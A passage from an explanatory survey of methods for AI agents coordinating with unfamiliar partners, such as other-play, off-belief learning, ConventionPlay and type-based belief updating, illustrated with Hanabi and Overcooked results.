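Blocking the only place to collect plates would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates ΔV, the amount by which each block reduces the partners' score, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). β starts at 0, which makes all blocks equally likely, and rises to 1 during training. When β is 1, a block that reduces the score by 3 points more than another is about 20 times less likely to be chosen.

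### What the 2026 comparison found

Kang and colleagues compared state blocking with earlier methods in a task where four agents start at the centre of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and the maximum score is 1,000. Agents from ordinary self-play averaged 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with partners from other training runs. Fictitious co-play raised the score with partners from other runs to 236, the highest among the earlier methods. Agents trained with state blocking scored 957 with those partners and 982 with copies of themselves.

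They also used the five Overcooked kitchens, where each soup delivered earns 20 points. The table shows the average cross-play score with partners from other runs of the same method, and the average training time per kitchen. The E3T method mixes random actions into the partner's policy.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Training time |
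|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 | 499 | 1 h 33 min |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 | 479 | 3 h 12 min |
| **MEP** | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 | 64 | 2 h 42 min |
| **E3T** | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 | 226 | 1 h 40 min |
| **Generative model** | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 | 240 | 6 h 33 min |
| **Many environments** | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 | 251 | 44 h 15 min for all five |
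| **State blocking** | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 | 493 | 2 h 27 min |

State blocking did best in four kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can work separately, ordinary self-play did just as well. Much of the improvement seems to come from the blocked partners. The score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38 without them, and to 119 when the blocks were chosen without regard to their cost.

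However, this comparison probably understates the earlier methods. Kang and colleagues ran those methods themselves and tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen. Their version of fictitious co-play trained each partner for 30 million steps instead of a billion and included no untrained copies. MEP scored 64 in a kitchen where plain self-play reached 499, and only 40 with copies of itself, which suggests something went wrong in training. Each method also faced its own partners, so the rows don't measure success with the same population. Kang and colleagues did test most of the methods with one another's partners and with 40 people, and report that state blocking did best on average in both tests.

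This comparison doesn't include ROTATE, whose paper predates state blocking. Both papers use the same five kitchens, but they score agents differently and use different test partners, so their results don't show which method is better.

### Choosing a method

Fictitious co-play is a sensible first choice when the designer knows little except that partners will vary in skill. It is easy to implement, and the self-play runs can be done in parallel. If the designer already knows a few conventions, writing partners by hand that follow them takes even less work and ensures that training includes those conventions.

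State blocking looks attractive when computing time is the main limit, since it took only about 58% longer than ordinary self-play. It suits tasks in which partners differ in where they go or which tools they use. It seems less suitable when partners differ in how they interpret a signal, because blocking a location won't necessarily change what a signal means.

Coverage sets work best in small tasks where the designer can estimate how many different responses are necessary. Rahman and colleagues point out that the number of training teams has to keep up with the number of possible combinations of teammates, which grows exponentially with team size. ROTATE doesn't need a fixed number of partners, so it is the better choice when important conventions may be hard to list and the designer can run repeated rounds of training.

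A generative model is worth trying when there are recordings of real partners, even a modest number. Without recordings, it mostly adds variety to partners the designer has already created by another method.

Training across environments is worthwhile when the system must work in many places. In Kang and colleagues' test, a single run of this training took 44 hours, as long as training with state blocking in about 18 kitchens separately. Developers can't train a separate policy for each of the thousands of junctions a fleet uses, but a robot that will always work in the same kitchen gains less from training in others.

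The mix of simulated partners affects the trained policy, whatever method generates them. If a set contains nine partners that wait for the vehicle on their right and one that goes by time of arrival, a policy trained for average performance will suit the nine better, even if most real drivers go by time of arrival. A designer who has counted how drivers behave at a few real junctions can sample simulated partners in those proportions. Without such counts, it is safer to group partners that need the same response and give each group equal weight.

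## Avoiding arbitrary conventions

The training methods above prepare a policy for many conventions. A designer can instead train a policy to rely only on what a stranger could work out from the task itself. This doesn't require a collection of simulated partners, but it works best when the strangers' designers have taken the same approach.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with the ten-lever game from the first section, in which two players get a reward of 1 if they pull the same one of nine identical levers and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Separately trained self-play agents match about one time in nine. The tenth lever is the only one that both designers can single out from the rules, and two agents that pull it get 0.9 every time.

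Strangers should pull the tenth lever as long as it pays more than 1/9. If it paid 0.12, they should still pull it, even though any pair with a shared convention would earn 1.

### Other-play

*Other-play* trains an agent as if its partner used different labels for the same task. The labels differ by a *symmetry*, which is a relabelling of the task's situations, observations and actions that leaves the effects of the actions and the rewards unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, swapping left and right everywhere gives the same task.

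Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises this score directly. Other-play maximises its average over all the symmetries φ, each equally likely:

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after the relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine identical levers. A pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1 in self-play but only 1/9 under this objective, because the shuffle usually moves the partner to another lever. A pair that always pulls the tenth lever scores 0.9 under both objectives.

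The designer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game and otherwise trains as usual. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five card colours, which gives 120 relabellings. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for the variant that also learned to predict playable cards. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 throughout.

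Shuffling the colours does not eliminate private codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Finding the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues supplied by hand. Treutlein and colleagues point out that finding them automatically is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) write in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that an existing algorithm can learn symmetries, but only approximately, and may miss some.

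Other-play can perform poorly when its list of symmetries is incomplete. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) applied other-play to a kitchen task by swapping the names of two ingredients. The agents still formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen. Centring each agent's view on itself removed many of these conventions, and the cross-play score reached 117. Other researchers had reported a score of 47 for other-play in this kitchen.

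Designers who know a task's symmetries can also build them into the network. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2022) presents a network that, when a situation is relabelled, relabels its actions to match. The method also works on already trained policies, and it improved how well they coordinated with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi.

Forkel and colleagues don't use the list. They add a bonus for *entropy*, which is highest when an agent chooses all its actions with equal probability. Most training includes a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but theirs is much larger. In one of their example games, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The pair scores 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, loses 2 if one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2, and scores 1 if either chooses 3.

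With a small bonus, each training run settles on option 1 or option 2, so agents from different runs often lose 2 points. Once the bonus's weight passes a threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 in this game, every run ends at the same policy. At a weight of 1.2, that policy chooses option 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. The designer then makes the agent always take its most likely action, so it always chooses option 3 and earns 1 point with any partner.

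Forkel and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in every fully cooperative task if the policy is a table with a separate entry for every possible history. They have only experimental results for neural networks, which real systems use. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a large bonus beat all earlier specialised methods in cross-play between training runs. But in another game, Yokai, a bonus large enough to make the runs agree produced an extremely poor policy. A designer can easily try a range of weights and measure self-play and cross-play scores at each one.

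### Ties that symmetry cannot break

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best method independent designers could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues tested this claim by stating the problem formally. In their *label-free coordination game*, each designer receives the same task with its labels shuffled at random, runs a learning algorithm on it, and keeps one of the resulting agents. The agents then play together in the original task. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the algorithm with the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

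Other-play doesn't always solve this problem, because several incompatible policies can have the same other-play score. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch. They see each other's first choice before making the second. They can only guess in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they guess again.

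Each plan averages 0.5 when both agents follow it, and other-play is equally likely to learn either. But when a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average is −0.5. If half of the agents learn each plan, the overall average is 0, no better than guessing in both rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues fix this by having each designer train several policies and keep the one that a shared rule ranks highest. The rule uses a randomly initialised neural network to assign a number to each possible course of play. They prove that other-play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem. But every designer has to use the same network, which is itself an arbitrary convention.

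A natural preference for repeating what worked would settle the two-lever example, but another of their games has no such rule. One player has an extra task at the end, which is unrelated to the earlier levers but makes the two players distinguishable. After a mismatch, one can therefore switch levers while the other stays, which guarantees a match next time. Other-play learns a policy of this kind, but nothing in the task suggests which player should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both choose at random after a mismatch, even though this scores lower on the formal problem. They conclude that the formal problem doesn't capture what researchers want from zero-shot coordination.

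### Off-belief learning

Many private codes involve no symmetry. Agents could use a hint that a card is green to also mean that the card is playable, or that another card isn't, though neither meaning follows from the rules. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents such codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions.

Off-belief learning starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At each decision, the agent estimates what it can't see as if all past actions had come from π₀. It then chooses the action that does best if everybody follows π₁ from then on. In the card game Hanabi, a random player would be equally likely to hint at a playable card or an unplayable one, so an agent told that a card is green learns only the card's color.

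They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5. Alice can switch on a light, end the game and earn 1 point, or lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Agents trained through self-play use the light as a code. When agents from separate training runs are paired, they earn 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the rest, because they may disagree about which animal the light stands for.

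Under off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as a random choice, so he learns nothing from it. His expected payoff from guessing is 0, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5.

If players take turns and the policy includes a small, fixed amount of randomness to handle ties, π₀ determines exactly one π₁. A designer can compute π₁ backwards from the last move, and the result doesn't depend on how training began. Separate training runs should therefore agree, and in Hanabi they nearly did, with agents scoring 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play.

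This policy gives up useful inferences as well as arbitrary ones. People reasonably assume, for example, that a partner who gives a hint has a reason for it. The designer can restore some of the useful inferences by using π₁ as the starting policy for a second level, that level for a third, and so on. By the fourth level, the scores were 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, also build up levels of reasoning, but they train agents to respond to agents at lower levels. Hu and colleagues had tried this in 2020, but their average cross-play scores did not exceed 2.5. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and report competitive results.

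Off-belief learning has trouble when players act simultaneously. "Off-Belief Learning" suggests ordering the moves but hiding the first from the second player. In the lever game, the second player would then assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. Nine of the levers would seem worth 0.1 each and the tenth 0.09, so the second player would choose among the nine. The first player, expecting this, would do the same, and they would match one time in nine. Other-play earns 0.9 in this game, so neither method is better in every task.

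### Coordinating on what both agents look at

Some tasks have no option that stands out as the tenth lever does. Benintendi and colleagues describe a game in which two players deliberate for seven steps and then have to pick the same card out of five. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions, which stops agents from agreeing on "always red" or "always left" but gives them nothing else to agree on. Agents trained this way match a fifth of the time, even with their own training partners.

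People in this situation would look at a card and watch where the other person looked. The 2026 method, called MATE, imitates this in three ways:

- It trains the agents with other-play, so they can't rely on a fixed colour or position.
- At each step, it shows each agent its partner's previous *attention map*, which records how much weight the partner's network gave to each part of the image.
- It rewards each agent for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to.

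The agents' attention gradually converges on one card, and both pick it. They matched 82% of the time in cross-play and 87% in self-play. Removing any of the three parts brought the cross-play match rate back down to about 20%. The comparison with other-play is partly unequal because MATE's agents receive information about each other during deliberation and the other-play agents do not. But agents that saw the maps without the reward for attending to objects did no better than chance, so the extra information wasn't enough by itself.

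The advantage was smaller in the kitchen, where only one cook sees the recipe. MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for training with a large entropy bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. The cooks' fields of view overlapped only about two-thirds of the time, and when they did, they shared an average of 11 of the 50 squares each cook could see. In a foraging task where two agents have to collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play and ordinary self-play scored 0.23.

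MATE also needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training. A greater obstacle for a vehicle fleet is that another company's vehicle would have to transmit its attention map in a format the fleet's software could use. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners trained by the same method. They leave open whether people could use the signal.

### Learning the partner's repertoire

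Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, argue against avoiding conventions. People don't always choose the option that a task's structure singles out, because their habits also come from personal experience and earlier interactions. Sriraman and colleagues therefore train an agent to find the best convention its partner can follow.

Most methods that train with diverse partners produce followers. If the partner opens with a poor convention, the agent adopts it, because in training no partner could ever change. ConventionPlay adds partners that can:

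1. Train many agents by self-play, each of which settles on one convention.
2. Pair them all with one another, and group agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group represents a convention.
3. Train adaptive partners, each with agents from at least two groups but never from all of them.
4. Train the final agent with the fixed and adaptive partners together.

The limits in the third step matter because, without them, every adaptive partner could follow every convention and the agent could insist on the best one. Since each partner has a different repertoire, the agent has to try a better convention and see whether the partner follows.

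The A/B game, where matching on A scores 2 and matching on B scores 1, shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a partner opens with B in a 20-round game. An agent that plays B throughout scores 20. An agent that tries A for two rounds and then returns to B scores 18 if the partner never changes. If the partner switches to A after seeing it once, the agent can keep playing A and score 38. Trying A risks 2 points to gain 18, so it is worthwhile if more than one partner in ten would switch.

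Sriraman and colleagues compared ConventionPlay with five earlier methods, two of them in two versions. In their matching game, the partners choose among eight actions for 20 rounds. In the rendezvous task, they must meet at one of six landmarks, and in the assembly task, they can build an object in five ways. The table shows scores when every convention has a different value, on a scale where 100 is the highest score possible in the task. Many partners can't follow the best convention, so even an ideal agent would average less than 100.

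| | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best earlier method | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game** | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| **Rendezvous** | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| **Assembly** | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The large difference in assembly comes from a deadlock in which two followers each wait for the other to commit. In the matching game, ConventionPlay kept trying other actions for three to six rounds with a partner fixed on the worst convention, while most other methods adopted the partner's convention after one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report that this lowered performance with fixed partners by 0–5%. But the loss was larger when only some of the conventions in the assembly task differed in value. ConventionPlay then scored 74 with fixed partners, compared with 81 for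 the best earlier method.

They also tested giving each convention equal weight in training, however common it was among the simulated partners. In a game where self-play found some conventions far more often than others, equal weighting raised the score by about 40% when partners were spread evenly over the conventions. This supports grouping partners by the response they need when the designer has no data on how common each kind of partner is.

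An earlier workshop version of the method grouped partners by their self-play scores. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledged in that version that these scores can't distinguish two conventions that score equally. The later method groups partners in a way that can distinguish them.

The comparison somewhat favours ConventionPlay because the same procedure produced its training partners and the adaptive test partners in the table. But ConventionPlay also did best with hand-written adaptive partners when every convention had a different value. The researchers gave the method the number of conventions to look for, which was never more than eight. A designer who knows little about a town's drivers would have to estimate this number.

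### Partners who already have conventions

Agents that avoid arbitrary conventions can still do badly with partners that use them. Hu and colleagues showed this in 2021 with three kinds of Hanabi partner. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that hints a card's number to tell its partner to play that card. Color Bot does much the same with colours, and Clone Bot imitates recorded games between people.

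| | Separately trained agents of the same kind | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

Other-play agents do very well with Rank Bot because they learned the same convention. Training shuffled the colours but not the numbers, so number hints were the obvious choice for a code. They score 4.1 with Color Bot, which uses colour hints instead. Off-belief agents are more reliable with outsiders, but they score far below other-play agents when paired with Rank Bot.

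In the three-player version, three copies of Clone Bot score 17.5 together. The best off-belief agents score 14.1 with Clone Bot, and other-play agents score 12.2, for cooperation gaps of 3.4 and 5.3. Avoiding arbitrary conventions still seems better than learning them by self-play, because in the 2020 study, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.8 with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

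Other-play discards information that an existing population may rely on. Left and right are symmetric for two robots about to collide, so other-play would favour slowing down if that is safe. This is sensible if the robots know nothing about each other, but in a town where everyone passes on the left, it delays the locals for no benefit.

The lever game shows how common a local convention has to be before a system should follow it. Suppose a share s of partners always pull lever 3, and the rest pull the tenth. Pulling lever 3 earns s on average, and pulling the tenth earns 0.9 × (1 − s), so lever 3 is better once s exceeds 47%. If the designer knows that the locals all use the same one of the first nine levers, but not which one, guessing earns s/9 on average, so the tenth lever remains better until s reaches 89%. When 80% of partners follow the local convention, knowing which lever they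 use raises the most a system can expect to earn per game from 0.18 to 0.8.

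## Recognising a partner and adapting during the interaction

A system that can follow several conventions still has to identify which one its partner follows. If the two interact for long enough, it can compare the partner's first actions with what various kinds of partner would have done, and choose its own behaviour accordingly.

### Updating beliefs about a partner

In the *type-based method*, the designer lists the policies a partner might follow, called *types*, and gives each a prior probability. (Loftin and colleagues instead use "type" to mean an agent's private preferences.) After each of the partner's actions, the system multiplies each type's probability by the probability that this type would have chosen that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

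Suppose a partner is equally likely to be one of two types, the first of which plays A 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. When the partner plays A, we multiply each type's prior probability by its chance of playing A, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the first type and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second. The first type's probability therefore rises to 0.40/0.55, or 73%. A second A raises it to 88% and a third to 95%.

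The system then plays a best response to the whole mixture. After three As, it expects another A with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775. In the A/B game, playing A is therefore worth 2 × 0.775 = 1.55 and playing B is worth 0.225. Identifying a partner is useful only when it changes what the system does, and here it has not, because A was already the better choice at the start. The system should switch to B only if it becomes more than 93% sure that its partner is the second type.

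Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study a general version called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. A type can be any program that turns the history into action probabilities, so tit-for-tat and fictitious play can both be types. The algorithm works through the possible continuations of the interaction and weights each by its current beliefs, which lets it account for both an action's payoff and what the action would reveal about the partner. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead, so practical versions look only a few rounds ahead or sample the continuations.

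### When the beliefs become correct

The system's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and no type starts with a probability of zero. Albrecht and colleagues prove this by extending a 1993 result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer.

The system may never find out which type of partner it has met. Suppose two types both cooperate for as long as the system does and differ only in how they react to a defection. If the system always cooperates, it predicts both types' behaviour perfectly but can't tell them apart. This does no harm while it keeps cooperating.

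Multiplying probabilities fails when a partner switches between types. If one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the partner picks one of the two types at random each round, both types have a probability of zero once the partner has played both actions. Adding the probabilities over the rounds instead gives the correct answer of one half each. But adding gives the wrong answer if the partner always plays A and the list contains that type and one that plays A or B at random. The sums then settle at 2/3 and 1/3, although the first type is certainly the right one. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if, in the long run, the types rarely choose the same action and rarely randomise.

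A system may also identify its partner too late to undo the effects of its early moves. In experiments on 78 two-action games, the system had a list of ten types that always included the partner's real one. It often identified the partner within three to five rounds and usually within 20. Yet its prior beliefs about the partner's type still affected its average payoff long afterwards, in some matches of 10,000 rounds. Those beliefs had influenced its opening moves, which influenced how the partner adapted to it.

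The system earned more when its prior favoured partner types with which it could earn a lot. When the prior favoured types that would do well themselves, the partner earned more, and the joint payoff and fairness also improved. The second prior therefore seems the better choice for a designer whose requirements include the partner's payoff.

### When the list is wrong

Wrong types do no harm if they lead the system to the right actions. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the system has to choose the same action once as a partner that alternates left, right, left, right. The system's list of possible types contains one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both predict "right" for the second move, so the system succeeds by then at the latest.

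If the only type on the list starts with right and then alternates, the system always chooses the wrong side while predicting success. Albrecht and colleagues call a list *critical* if it can trap the system in this way. They prove that a system completes its task as often as one that knows the partner's real type, provided that its list isn't critical and it only chooses actions that the informed system might also choose. The proof assumes that the system's only goal is to finish, however long that takes. Checking the condition on actions requires knowing the real types, so the check is more useful in simulation than on the road. A simpler precaution is to add a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch, which can eventually get the system out of the trap.

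The system's beliefs only compare the listed types with one another, so they don't show that the list is wrong. For example, if the two types play A 80% and 30% of the time and the partner plays A half the time, then after 50 As in 100 rounds the system favours the second type by about 800,000 to 1. It therefore plays B in the A/B game and earns 0.5 per round, when A would have earned 1. But a partner of the second type would play A at least 50 times in 100 rounds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 interactions, so the system is almost certain of a type that clearly doesn't fit.

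Albrecht and colleagues turn this check into an automatic test. The system generates artificial records of what a type would have done, scores them, and rejects the type if the partner's real actions score too differently. The best versions of the test were right nearly all the time when the partner's actions didn't depend on the system's. When the partner reacted to the system, the test often failed to reject wrong types because the system's usual behaviour never led the partner to act differently from them. Accuracy improved when the system acted at random, but a system can rarely do that with a real partner.

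Albrecht and colleagues suggest that, once the test has rejected every type, the agent try other types or a safe default, such as the strategy that guarantees the security value. In a cooperative task, that default can give a very low payoff (2/3 per round in the A/B game). A policy trained with many partners, or one trained to avoid arbitrary conventions, is probably a better fallback.

### Reusing what worked with past teammates

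Writing down types by hand is difficult in a task like soccer. In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, Barrett and Stone (2015) introduced PLASTIC-Policy, which instead learns a policy for each past team and reuses these policies with new teams. They tested it in simulated robot soccer.

*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) describes how an agent can match a new team to the past teams it most resembles. For each past team, the agent keeps a policy for playing with that team and a record of how situations developed. When it joins a new team, it uses similar situations in each record to predict what will happen next, then measures the error, or loss, of each prediction. It multiplies its belief in each past team by 1 − η × loss, where η is a constant, and follows the policy for the most likely one. With η = 0.1, a loss of 1 reduces that belief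 by only 10%, so one surprising move doesn't rule out a past team.

*Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) tested the approach with more than 40 unknown teams in one task and 7 in another. The approach relies on new teammates resembling past ones. Various independent developers had built these teams without ensuring that they were similar, yet the system found enough resemblance to adapt quickly. This is better evidence than most of the field has, since researchers often generate the training and test partners by the same method.

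Following the policy for the most likely team can be a mistake while the system is unsure. In the earlier three-option game, option 3 always scores 1. If the system is 60% sure that its partner will choose option 1, and otherwise expects option 2, choosing option 1 scores an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Option 3 remains better until the system is 75% sure that its partner will choose option 1.

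### Learning to summarise a partner

Another approach is to train a neural network to summarise a partner's behaviour as a few numbers, and to train one policy that takes this summary as an input. The policy can then respond to partners whose behaviour falls between that of the partners it trained with. Researchers call the summary a *latent* representation because nobody specifies what the numbers mean.

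*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) describes two such methods. PECAN estimates a partner's skill level from previous games. PALM represents the partner's policy and adjusts the representation during use, based on earlier interactions with that partner. Both need some history with the partner, which a vehicle at a junction won't have.

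*CooT* (2025) presents a network that adapts its actions to the recent interaction without choosing from a library. It scored 38.3 in the Coordination Ring kitchen from Overcooked, compared with 19.4 for PLASTIC. This doesn't show that libraries are generally worse, because the result comes from one kitchen and the CooT researchers used their own version of PLASTIC. Libraries also make failures easier to diagnose, because an engineer can look up which past team the system matched to the current one, but can learn very little from a list of unlabelled numbers.

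### Choosing among specialists

One policy trained with many partners can, in principle, learn to recognise each of them, but Ni and colleagues argue that it often learns behaviour that is tolerable with everyone. In their example, a 16-round game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if he declines to guess. He sees the right answer after each round, so he could learn Alice's code. As the number of training partners grew, a single policy for Bob adapted less well than a system that chose among specialists.

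Their method uses *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others intend, believe or want. It has four steps:

1. Train a pool of partners by self-play, with random extra rewards that give them different habits.
2. Group partners that do well together. The similarity of two pairs is their total score after swapping partners, divided by their total score before. If two pairs score 200 each, and 150 each after swapping, their similarity is 300/400 = 0.75.
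3. Train one best-response policy for each group.
4. Train one network per group to predict what its members will do next, such as fetching an onion, and a general network that makes the same prediction for partners from any group.

The system starts each game with a randomly chosen policy because it has no observations yet. At every step, it compares each group's predictions with those of the general network and uses the policy for the group whose predictions have been closest so far.

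Ni and colleagues trained ten partners and tested the method with ten new ones in seven Overcooked kitchens. The method matched or beat a single best-response policy in six kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, the researchers varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners, and the method gained more from larger pools than the single policy did. Performance changed little when they fixed the number of groups at values from two to five.

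The new partners came from the same training procedure as the old ones, with different random rewards, so the groups were likely to fit them. The general network has also learned only from the pool. If a stranger behaves like nobody in the pool, one group's predictions will still be closest to the general network's, and the system will pick that group's policy. It needs a separate check, like the one above, to detect that no group fits.

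### Estimating what a partner can do

All these methods learn how a partner behaves in one task. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, estimate what the partner is able to do, because this carries over to other tasks. If a person leaves a bulky object for the household robot, they may be unable to lift it, or they may have chosen not to. An inability to lift it will matter in other chores too.

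One system describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. After each task, the system samples 500 possible lists. For each one, it plans how the two agents would have done the task if that list were correct, and it keeps the list if the plan resembles what happened. If most of the lists kept so far include a capability, the system assumes the partner has that capability. It then plans the next task for both agents but carries out only its own part.

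In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. At first, the simulated person had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. That share fell below 30% with a highly capable person and below 5% with a less capable one.

Results from a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities show that a partner's capabilities can reveal little about its conventions. After five tasks, the system was wrong about roughly two of the ten capabilities. It assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions, but with two of the three kinds of partner, the share of corrected actions hardly changed. There were several good ways to make the dish, and the system still couldn't infer which one the partner intended to use.

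People's capabilities were harder still to infer. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games from 15 participants, each playing with certain actions disabled. The original method got 46–75% of the capabilities wrong, where random guessing would get 50% wrong. It compares a person's actions with a single ideal plan, which people rarely follow. A second version compares them with up to 50 plans and accepts a list of capabilities if any plan is close enough to what the person did. Its error rates were 29%, 39% and 27% for the three kinds of restriction.

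This is a large improvement, but the first and third kinds each remove three of the ten capabilities, so a system that assumed its partner could do everything would get 30% wrong, almost the same as the improved method. The method also relies on the partner correcting the system's actions, so that the record shows what the partner wanted. A household robot could let its owner make these corrections, but a vehicle can't let other drivers do so.

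### When to probe

A *probe* is an action the system takes partly to see how its partner reacts. For example, the system might try A for two rounds with a partner that plays B, and what it learns can be well worth the two points it loses. Some probes involve no such loss. If a robot has two equally quick routes to a shelf, it can probe without losing time by taking the one that different types of partner would react to differently.

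Other probes can provoke the partner. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate after the system cooperates. If the system defects, one type switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1, and the other with probability 0.5. Suppose the game is the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff for mutual cooperation is 1 higher than for mutual defection, and the partner keeps cooperating if the defection doesn't trigger the switch.

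If both types are equally likely, a single test defection has a 30% chance of ending cooperation. With 100 rounds to go, it gains 1 point immediately and loses an average of 30 later. If the partner does start defecting, the probability that it is the touchier type rises to 83%, but the system can learn nothing more about its type because both types now behave identically. Knowing the type would have little value anyway, since the best policy with either is to cooperate until the last few rounds.

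A planner that looks far enough ahead would avoid this probe, provided its list of possible partner types includes these. One that considers only the current round counts the extra point but not the later loss. Looking further ahead doesn't help if the list contains only forgiving types.

A probe may have offended the partner if the partner's behaviour changes right after the system does something unusual and stays changed after the system returns to normal. In any one interaction this could be a coincidence, so a developer can compare how often partners' behaviour changes after a probe with how often it changes at other times. If it changes much more often after probes, the system should probe less or choose milder probes.

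### How fast to forget

A partner may also change for its own reasons, such as getting tired or learning a better method. A system that gives all past actions equal weight can take a long time to detect the change. Suppose a partner plays A 80% of the time for 100 rounds, then switches to 30%. The evidence from the first 100 rounds is so strong that the system takes about 92 more rounds to rate the 80% and 30% types as equally likely again.

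The remedy is to use only recent actions, but a short memory makes mistakes even when the partner hasn't changed. With the same two types, the trade-off is:

| Actions the system uses | Rounds until it notices the change | Chance of favouring the wrong type if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| **All 100 or more** | about 92 | almost none |
| **Last 20** | about 10 | 1% |
| **Last 3** | about 2 | 10% |

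The right memory length depends on how often partners change. Ni and colleagues tried memories of 1 to 400 steps and found that longer ones generally did better, but their test partners followed fixed policies, so forgetting could not help. Tisnikar and colleagues changed a simulated partner's capabilities after five tasks. Their method recovered and ended up wrong about roughly one capability in ten. It counts evidence from all tasks, however old, so it would probably recover more slowly from a change after 50 tasks.

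A system can estimate its partner's type from both a long and a short memory of the partner's behaviour. If the two estimates begin to differ although the system itself has done nothing new, the partner has probably changed. If neither memory ever yielded good predictions, it is more likely that the system's list of possible types never included the right one.

### When both sides adapt

Many types describe a partner that isn't trying to identify the system. If the partner is trying to, two sensible methods can make each other fail. Suppose two robots must swerve to the same side. Each assumes the other is either a left type, which goes left 90% of the time, or a right type, which goes right 90% of the time. The first robot initially gives the left type a probability of 60%, and the second gives the right type 60%.

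The first robot goes left and the second goes right. Each now assigns a probability of about 86% to the other being the opposite type from the one it expected, so both switch sides and miss each other again. The second observation exactly cancels the first and returns both robots to their starting beliefs. They repeat this forever, even though each responds as well as it can to its beliefs.

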